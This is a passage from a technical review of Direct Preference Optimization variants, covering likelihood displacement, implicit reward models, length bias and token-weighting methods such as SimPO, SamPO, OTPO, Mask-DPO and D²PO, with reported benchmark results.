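Razin and colleagues removed the long sum by making the chosen and rejected responses one token each. They trained on one prompt at a time, and each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Before DPO, each model had one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

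| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

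Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the same word. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability moves to a token with the opposite meaning, which tended to happen when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning. The results were much the same without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, which uses the same margin as DPO but a different loss.

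Their explanation starts with the model's last layer, which has an output vector for every token. A token's raw score is the inner product of its output vector with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. To raise one token's score relative to another's, training moves the hidden vector along the difference between their output vectors. This also raises the score of any third token whose output vector points the same way.

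A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. The difference "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden vector in the positive direction, towards "Yes". For a small step, each token's log-probability changes in proportion to its position minus the probability-weighted average position, which is −0.85. The changes are therefore proportional to −1.15 for "Never", −0.15 for "No" and +1.85 for "Yes". The model now ranks "No" further above "Never", which matches the label, but it is also more likely to answer "Yes".

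For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. With $h_t$ for the hidden vector from which the model predicts token $t$,

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}h_t^{\,w},\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}h_t^{\,l}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}h_t^{\,w}\Big\rVert^2$$

Like the condition of Yuan and colleagues, this compares an inner product with a squared norm and sums over all positions with a coefficient of one. The exact theory has a separate coefficient for each pair of positions, but Razin and colleagues found these to be mostly positive and set them all to one.

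They tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset, by training models on subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity. On UltraFeedback, the ordering by CHES matched the severity of displacement exactly, and with the least similar pairs the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had pointed to, predicted almost nothing. Counting changed words is therefore a poor test for displacement in general, though this doesn't refute the earlier observation, which concerned nearly identical pairs.

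In the most worrying result, DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even though they were being trained only to refuse them. Razin and colleagues had the models write two answers to each prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. Since the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Held-out prompts showed similar drops.

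Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

### Equal weights or the loss itself?

The one-token experiments show that displacement doesn't require equal weighting. A one-token response has no irrelevant tokens to dilute it and no shared steps to protect, yet the chosen token's probability still fell by up to 0.96. That leaves the fact that the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected implicit rewards. Rewards of 0.4 and −0.6 give the same margin as −5 and −6, so the loss is the same for both pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the related point that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

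Several remedies leave the token weights unchanged. Pal and colleagues proposed a version of DPO with a penalty that applies when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. *ACPO* (2026) treats the chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically in models that handle images and text. The chosen response's implicit reward declined markedly after step 1,000 under ordinary DPO but held steady under the asymmetric rule. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by changing the divergence that keeps the model close to its reference. Better data also helped in the filtering experiment.

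For long responses, equal weights probably make displacement worse, because they count the shared material fully in the inner product. Token weights are unlikely to eliminate displacement, though, and a gain from them can be hard to interpret. In the earlier example with squared norms of 4 and 9, halving the weight of every rejected token, without selecting between tokens, turns the chosen response's change from −1 to +1.5 and the rejected response's change from −4 to +0.5. So a method that lowers the weights of rejected tokens may reduce displacement simply because it penalises the rejected response less.

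### Implicit rewards and surface wording

Another weakness of the log-ratios shows up when the implicit reward has to rank responses that the model hasn't seen. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a layer that turns the hidden vector for the complete response into one number. Both started from the same language models and trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

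In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether a model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly, including on new prompts. When the responses were reworded, for example as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned the reverse of the intended preference for the new words.

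This happens because tokens compete for probability. Training that raises the probability of "yes" at some point in a response takes probability from the alternatives at that point, including "certainly". An explicit reward model has no such competition. If "yes" and "certainly" lead to similar hidden vectors, raising the reward for one also raises it for the other.

The gap is smaller but still clear on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

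| Test set | Explicit (accuracy, %) | Implicit (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, and as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. If they generalised poorly overall, they would have done worse in both cases. Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better on new subjects.

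They also tested other explanations for the gap, such as the implicit reward model having the harder task of learning to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that it doesn't have to learn to write them. To score correct responses higher by a margin of δ, the model has to raise their probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which may still leave that probability tiny. In one experiment, models learned to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on new graphs, against 98.0 for the explicit one, but never wrote a valid route itself. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap on ordinary data either.

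The remaining test bears most directly on equal weights. An implicit reward uses the hidden vectors at every position, including mid-sentence ones where the meaning is incomplete, while an explicit reward uses only the last. To test whether this difference explains the gap between the two, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the hidden vectors of all positions, and the gap remained. They acknowledge that the intermediate positions could still do harm when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

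The finding is therefore mainly about log-ratios themselves. The theorem behind it assumes that every response is one token long and that the hidden vectors are fixed. Under those conditions, the implicit reward stays at 50 per cent accuracy on tokens it never saw in training, whereas an explicit reward can do better. No set of token weights would change that, because a larger weight on "yes" only strengthens the push against "certainly". Weights might still reduce how much incidental wording the model picks up from the rest of a long response, but these experiments kept every token weight at one, so they don't show whether this happens.

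## How does response length enter the sum?

The tokens that dilute the margin also make it depend on length. Since total weight equals length under standard DPO, a response of 300 tokens enters the margin with three times the total weight of one with 100. With $\bar\ell$ for the average log-ratio of a response, the margin is

$$m=\beta\big(|y_w|\,\bar\ell^{\,w}-|y_l|\,\bar\ell^{\,l}\big)$$

Take β = 0.1 and give both responses the same average.

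| Average log-ratio | Implicit reward, 100 tokens | Implicit reward, 300 tokens | Predicted preference for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.05 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 27% |

Equal weighting therefore favours the longer answer only where log-ratios are positive on average. The sign depends largely on which model wrote the text. When the trained model writes a response, the expected log-ratio at each token is its KL divergence from the reference model at that point, which is never negative, so its long answers tend to have high implicit rewards. On text from the reference model, the expected log-ratio is zero or negative, so extra length tends to lower the score. This fits a finding in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises that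 finding as a weak correlation between implicit reward and length on the training data, but a substantial one on responses from the trained model.

Training can also lower the loss through length alone. If it raised every log-ratio by the same small amount $c$, the margin would change by $\beta c(|y_w|-|y_l|)$. If chosen responses are longer on average, this lowers the loss without teaching the model anything about quality. A model cannot raise the probability of every token, because probabilities must add up to one, but it can favour tokens common in both kinds of response over tokens that appear in neither. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified setting. There, a constant score per token makes summed rewards vary with length, and the effect disappears if the constant is zero or the sum is divided by length.

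Two other explanations are less convincing. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a longer chosen response inflates the margin m and so contributes more to the update. But the update scales with σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities of whole responses and finds a larger derivative for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But training follows the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, where this difference cancels because both log-probabilities have coefficients of the same size.

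An experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one with only longer chosen responses and one with only shorter ones. The starting model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. Training with DPO on the first subset raised the average to 51.0, while training on the second lowered it to 40.6. When they gave both responses in each pair the same total weight, training on the second subset gave an average of 49.7. Since the pairs were the same, most of the drop must come from how DPO used them.

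### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues made the first of the corrections. They subtract λ for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which leads to

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

This leaves every token weight at one, because it adds λ/β to each token's log-ratio instead of multiplying it. The addition changes how strongly the model learns from each pair. If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and λ = 0.01, the added term is 0.01 × (300 − 100) = 2. At the start of training, this lowers the factor that scales the update from 0.5 to 0.12. If the lengths are swapped, the factor rises to 0.88.

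In the datasets Park and colleagues used, chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in the dialogue data and 38 against 35 in the Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO nevertheless made Pythia 2.8B write answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. With the length penalty, lengths stayed close to those of the model before DPO. The penalty barely changed GPT-4's verdicts overall, but at matched length, penalised models with a small β beat unpenalised models with β = 0.5 by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries.

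Later work has found limits to the penalty. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, length still explained 19 to 37 per cent of the variance in implicit reward on the models' own responses in 11 of 12 penalised settings. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a rival correction, found that the penalty removed 77 to 89 per cent of the extra length that DPO causes. The penalty also overcorrected, so that the implicit reward favoured the shorter response in pairs that differed in length.

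### Dividing by length

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed two months after the penalty, replaces the sum with an average:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})-\gamma$$

SimPO gives each token a weight of $1/|y|$, so every response has a total weight of 1. It also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a target margin γ. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in four settings with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's answers were within 1 per cent of the length of DPO's.

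Removing SimPO's division by response length cut the win rate of one Mistral model from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's 15.1, and led to long, repetitive text. Across held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But this ablation probably overstates the effect division would have on DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so without division, extra tokens can only lower the summed score, because log-probabilities are never positive. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO offsets much of this by subtracting the reference model's log-probability.

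A simpler variant, length-normalised DPO, keeps the reference model but averages the log-ratios instead of summing them. If both responses have the same average log-ratio, the margin is zero whatever their lengths. Each token's coefficient is β divided by the response length, so β has to be much larger than in standard DPO. With β = 5, the coefficient is 0.05 for each token of a 100-token response and 0.017 for each token of a 300-token response.

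### Does the average break DPO's derivation?

If each response's implicit reward is divided by its length, the margin generally no longer equals the difference in total reward. For an ideal DPO model, the implicit reward is the total reward minus the value of the prompt, $V_1$, which cancels in the margin. After division, the $V_1$ terms become $V_1/|y_w|$ and $V_1/|y_l|$, which cancel only if the responses have the same length.

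Suppose the chosen response has a total reward of 3 over 300 tokens, the rejected one has 2 over 100, and $V_1$ is 1. Subtracting $V_1$ from each reward gives sums of 2 and 1, which rank the pair correctly. Dividing by length gives averages of about 0.007 and 0.010, which reverse the ranking. Averaging preserves the ranking when one total reward is above $V_1$ and the other is below it, because the averages then have opposite signs.

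Huang and colleagues similarly object that the normalised objective maximises the average reward per token instead of the total. When they added length normalisation to their own token weights, scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. They speculate that the mismatch between average and total reward explains the drop.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training chat models, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adopted this variant on *Tulu 3*'s recommendation, but it describes DPO as "inherently length-normalized", which is true only of this variant. *Limite 1B* (2026) also uses length-normalised DPO, with β = 5, to keep length from counting as quality.

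SimPO has done less well in this line of work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared it with DPO using the same data and starting model. SimPO's mean score over eleven benchmarks was 62.4, against 63.4 for DPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 it scored 28.4 against 36.1. Averaging over tokens can clearly work, as it did in Tulu 3, but that success doesn't carry over to every method that averages.

### Trimming the longer response

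SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, draws equally many tokens from both responses and ignores the rest. If $n$ is the shorter length,

$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\left(\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell^{\,l}_t\right),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=n=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of positions. For responses of 100 and 300 tokens, all tokens of the shorter one count, and each token of the longer one has a one-in-three chance of counting.

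With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 23.2 per cent to 32.0 per cent and cut the average answer from 422 to 375 tokens. In a test with a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators accepted 78 per cent of SamPO's answers and 72 per cent of DPO's. But SamPO's Reddit summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54, and in the tests of *BA-DPO*, SamPO models wrote longer answers than DPO models at both model sizes tried.

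SimPO instead made replies too short when Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data. The replies averaged 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to provide links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the starting model's 79 per cent of the time, so a high win rate does not rule out answers that are too short.

Liu and colleagues keep the whole response but discount its excess part. Their method, LD-DPO, scores a response as

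$$s_{\text{LD}}=\beta\left(\sum_{t\le n}\ell_t+\alpha\sum_{t>n}\ell_t\right),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

LD-DPO gives a weight of α to the tokens in the longer response that exceed the shorter one's length. Setting α to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. The best value was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so the extra tokens carried some useful preference information. On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six settings, with answers 8 to nearly 40 per cent shorter than DPO's. However, Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α and list only one setting for each competing method.

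None of these corrections accounts for what each token contributes. In the earlier example, where five of 300 tokens decide the preference, dividing by length shrinks signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.72. SamPO is as likely to drop a decisive token as an irrelevant one. LD-DPO discounts tokens by position, so it treats a factual error in the last paragraph of a long answer the same way as padding. For this reason, ConfPO adds token selection to SimPO.

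### Matching tokens by optimal transport

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, try to equalise the totals and choose between tokens at once. They start from the token-level margin with a free weight on every log-ratio:

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{i=1}^{|y_w|}\omega^w_i\,\ell^{\,w}_i-\sum_{j=1}^{|y_l|}\omega^l_j\,\ell^{\,l}_j\right)$$

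Several earlier methods then become rules for setting ω. The last two columns apply each rule to a pair with 100 and 300 tokens.

| Method | Weight of a token | Total, shorter response | Total, longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| SimPO | 1 divided by the length | 1 | 1 |
| SamPO | 1 if sampled, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 1 up to the shorter length, then 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
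| OTPO | from the matching | 100 | 100 |

OTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, weights pairs of tokens. A table Γ holds one number for each pair of a chosen and a rejected token, and the margin becomes $\beta\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}(\ell^{\,w}_i-\ell^{\,l}_j)$. A chosen token's weight is the sum of its row, and a rejected token's weight is the sum of its column. The row sums and the column sums both add up to the total of all entries in Γ, so the two responses have equal total weight.

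To fill in the table, OTPO borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. The cost $M_{ij}$ of matching two tokens is the distance between their hidden vectors in the model's last layer. The method then solves

$$\min_\Gamma\ \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}+\epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}+\epsilon_2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf 1,\mathbf 1)+\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^\top\mathbf 1,\mathbf 1)\big)$$

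The first term favours matches between similar tokens, the second spreads each token's weight over several partners, and the third keeps the weights near DPO's value of one. OTPO then rescales Γ so that its entries sum to the length of the shorter response.

Suppose the chosen response has two tokens, A and B, the rejected one has a, b and c, and c resembles neither A nor B. An invented solution might be:

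| | a | b | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The unmatched token c keeps less than a third of its DPO weight. Li and colleagues reason that content found in both responses is more likely to answer the question, much as a majority vote picks the most common answer. DPO-BMC takes nearly the opposite approach and gives extra weight to tokens that differ. The two methods can still favor some of the same tokens, because matched tokens don't have to be identical. For example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" may well have similar hidden vectors.

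### Results from one starting model

Four of these studies trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%), with the change in answer length relative to DPO in brackets where available.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 48.1 |
| Length penalty | 41.1 | 27.4 (−11%) | 41.1 (−19%) | – |
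| SimPO | 44.7 (−1%) | 31.3 (−11%) | 39.1 (−5%) | 47.6 (−19%) |
| SamPO | – | 32.0 (−11%) | 40.8 (−6%) | 52.2 (−17%) |
| LD-DPO | – | – | 44.0 (−22%) | 52.1 (−6%) |
| OTPO | – | – | – | 53.4 (−17%) |

In every column, the study's own method scores best. SimPO clearly beats DPO in the first two columns and falls slightly behind in the others. The studies used different training pairs and tuning, and DPO's scores alone range from 23.2 to 48.1, so a lead of a point or two within one column is weak evidence for a method. The reduction in answer length is more consistent across the studies.

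The 10.9 per cent improvement reported in OTPO's abstract is a lead over DPO of 5.2 points in length-controlled win rate. The raw win rate in that setting fell from 51.5 to 47.6 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's preference for longer answers. In three further settings, with a smaller Llama model or a different dataset, the length-controlled gain over DPO was 0.5 to 1.7 points. Two human experts also compared each method's answers to 50 questions with the starting model's. They preferred OTPO's answers 62 and 64 per cent of the time, and DPO's 46 and 50 per cent of the time. With so few questions, each figure is uncertain by about seven points.

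Li and colleagues also kept the matching but varied the total weight. When they rescaled each response's weights to its own length, as in DPO, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.4 to 48.5 per cent, barely above DPO. Without any rescaling, it was 26.4 per cent. Most of the gain in this setting therefore depends on giving both responses the same total weight. With equal totals, weighting all tokens within a response equally came within a point of the full method.

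## Which tokens carry the preference?

OTPO weights tokens by comparing hidden vectors, which don't record what a reader liked or disliked. More direct evidence comes from two studies that marked the faulty parts of a response and gave them a different weight, one using human annotators and the other an automatic fact-checker.

### Corrected passages in image descriptions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to stop a model called Muffin from hallucinating, or describing things that an image doesn't show. Annotators rewrote only the passages in Muffin's descriptions that didn't match the image. The original description became the rejected response and the corrected version the chosen one. The dataset has about 1,400 pairs, and the average response has 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Objects account for 41.2 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20.3 per cent and numbers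 for 16.5 per cent.

Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary pairs are harder to learn from because the two descriptions are written separately, so they differ in phrasing and style as well as accuracy. Annotators also struggle to rank two long descriptions when each has its own mistakes. Pairing a description with its corrected version avoids both problems.

The loss then gives the corrected passages more weight. With $C$ for the tokens in those passages and $U$ for the unchanged ones, the score of a response is

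$$s(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{N}\Big(\sum_{t\in U}\ell_t+k\sum_{t\in C}\ell_t\Big),\qquad N=|U|+k\,|C|,\qquad k=5$$

In a response of 80 tokens, 10 of them corrected, $N$ is 70 + 50 = 120. The corrected tokens make up an eighth of the response but receive 42 per cent of the weight. Dividing by $N$ also sets the total weight of every response to 1, as in SimPO.

To compare the methods, annotators looked for hallucinations in responses to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one error.

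| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on questions about images | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| The same, then DPO on corrected pairs | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| The same, with weighted passages | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The weights lowered the overall rate by 2 points, which is three responses out of 146. Six fewer responses had errors about positions, but four more had errors about numbers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also changes more than the weights, since DPO sums the log-ratios and the weighted rule averages them.

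The small gain makes sense because the pairs were built from responses that share most of their text, so much of the irrelevant material cancels out of the margin before any weighting.

The corrections had a larger effect than the token weights. DPO with equal weights cut the error rate by 7.6 points after the initial fine-tuning. Training on 200 corrected pairs also gave about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many ordinary ranked pairs from another project. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that editing the pairs helped more than weighting the tokens.

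### Leaving sentences out of the loss

Token weights should matter more when the two responses are separate texts, because few of their per-token terms cancel. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask-DPO* on factual questions, where an answer usually mixes true and false sentences. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, then labelled each sentence as correct or not. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response.

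Mask-DPO learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. If $c_t$ is 1 for a token in a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, the margin is

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}c^w_t\,\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}(1-c^l_t)\,\ell^{\,l}_t\right)$$

Suppose each answer has six sentences of 20 tokens. The chosen answer contains one false sentence, and the rejected answer contains two true ones. DPO raises the probability of the false sentence and lowers that of the two true ones. Mask-DPO gives the tokens in these three sentences zero weight, so the total weight is 100 for the chosen answer and 80 for the rejected one, compared with 120 for each under DPO. The masked sentences still serve as context for the sentences after them.

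Gu and colleagues trained on the same pairs with and without the mask, then tested the models on 177 questions about new topics. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and FactScore, a separate method that computes the percentage of correct facts.

| Model | ANAH-v2 (%) | FactScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Mask-DPO's 9.1-point lead over DPO on ANAH-v2 calls for some caution, because the annotator that scored the test also supplied the training labels. The lead on FactScore is only 2.1 points, but all gains are smaller there. On both measures, Mask-DPO improved on the starting model about one and a half times as much as DPO did, so the shared annotator probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

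Mask-DPO also removes part of the penalty on the rejected response, which could help by reducing likelihood displacement. Gu and colleagues tested a version of DPO from Pal and colleagues that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. It scored 67.1 on ANAH-v2, slightly below ordinary DPO, so protecting the chosen response doesn't seem to be enough. Randomly masking the same number of sentences would be a better control, but their comparisons don't include this.

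Poorly chosen weights can do worse than equal ones. SePO, which selects tokens using a second model, scored 58.5 in the same test. Gu and colleagues suspect that the second model failed because it hadn't been trained on this task.

How the training answers were produced mattered even more than the mask, and a correct mask can't compensate for a systematic difference between how the chosen and rejected answers were produced. When a different model wrote the training answers, Mask-DPO's score fell from 77.5 to 59.4. When only the chosen answers were written with a reference document in the prompt, it fell to 39.4, below the score before training.

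The results on biographies, which Gu and colleagues used as an unfamiliar task, are more mixed. Mask-DPO raised the FactScore, the percentage of claims that are correct, from 30.3 to 39.4, partly because the model made fewer claims. Incorrect facts fell from an average of 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, an earlier method that applies ordinary DPO to factual accuracy, scored 38.0 and kept 15.9 correct facts per answer.

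### The value and cost of independent marks

If a rule estimates importance from a model's probabilities and the trained model improves, it's hard to know whether the rule found the right tokens or helped by changing the total weight or the strength of the updates. With independent marks, we know before training which passages are wrong. Gu and colleagues also used the same pairs with and without the mask. Mask-DPO is therefore the cleanest of these tests of unequal weights, though the mask still changes the total weight.

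The marks cover only whether a sentence is true, so Mask-DPO still promotes a true sentence in the chosen response if it is irrelevant or rude. The marks are also coarse, since a 20-token sentence may be marked false because of one wrong date. Gu and colleagues expect finer marks to work better but note that suitable annotators are lacking.

Marking tokens by hand takes a lot of work. The RLHF-V data contain about 3,700 corrections, and for each one a person had to examine an image and write replacement text. Training on them took less than an hour on eight GPUs, so the corrections probably cost more than the training.

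Mask-DPO used 32 answers per question, or about 257,000 in total. If each answer had five sentences, roughly the starting model's average on the test questions, the annotator had to check about 1.3 million sentences. Most of this checking was done to find the best and worst answers, which the DPO comparison also needed. For a dataset that already has preference labels, the annotator would need to check only two answers per question. The annotator also needs reference information for each question, which is much easier to find for a historical fact than for the tone of an apology.

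### Weights that decay with position

If importance depended on position alone, nobody would have to mark anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, propose a method called D²PO on this basis. It counts tokens from zero and multiplies each log-ratio by a power of γ:

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{|y_w|-1}\gamma^t\,\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t=0}^{|y_l|-1}\gamma^t\,\ell^{\,l}_t\right),\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

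A γ of 1 gives DPO. The best value in their experiments was 0.98, which produces these weights:

| Token | Weight | Total weight up to this token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| 35th | 0.50 | 25.3 |
| 100th | 0.14 | 43.4 |
| 300th | 0.002 | 49.9 |

Shao and colleagues give two empirical reasons for the decay. They compared three chat models before and after DPO, and found that the KL divergence between the two versions of each model was largest at the first tokens and declined along the response. They also found that models predict later tokens with more confidence, with average probabilities of up to about 0.9, and concluded that early tokens have more room for improvement. Improving the opening should also improve the rest of the answer.

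They add a theoretical bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Let $H$ be the number of tokens, $R$ the largest possible reward for a token, and $S$ the total weight, $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. Let ε be the average distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The bound is

$$2R\big(H-S+\varepsilon S^2\big)$$

A stronger decay lowers the total weight $S$. This increases the first part of the bound, $H-S$, because the training objective counts less of the later reward, but it reduces the second part, which comes from the model's imperfect choices. For a fixed ε, the bound is lowest at $S=1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 50 when ε is 0.01. If ε is below $1/(2H)$, equal weights give the lowest bound.

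This shows that a discount may help an imperfect model, but not that early tokens matter more to readers, because the bound allows the same maximum reward at every position. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the γ that minimises it may not produce the best model.

### Results of the decay

Shao and colleagues trained each of three models twice on UltraFeedback, once with its original responses and once with new responses that the model itself generated and a reward model ranked. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard.

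| Model and responses | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, D²PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 40.3 | 43.0 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 48.8 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 50.2 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, original | 49.3 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, new | 47.6 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, new | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, new | 53.3 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 62.3 |

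D²PO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. Human evaluators also preferred D²PO for Gemma, choosing its answer on 116 of 200 AlpacaEval prompts and DPO's on 48, with 36 ties. On Arena-Hard, they chose D²PO's answer 107 times and DPO's 31 times, with 62 ties. D²PO also preserved some existing skills better. DPO lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.7 to 56.7, while D²PO lowered it only to 61.4.

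D²PO's gains are fairly convincing, but the explanation for them is less so. With γ at 0.98, responses of 100 and 300 tokens have total weights of 43.4 and 49.9, so the decay nearly removes the effect of length. Equal totals accounted for most of OTPO's gain. But they can't explain all of D²PO's lead, because SamPO also has equal totals and reached only 47.2, 55.2 and 53.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with the new responses.

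The difference might also come from the size of the total weight, which is about 50, far below the several hundred that DPO and SamPO often have. Shao and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for all three methods, so DPO with a smaller β might recover part of the difference.

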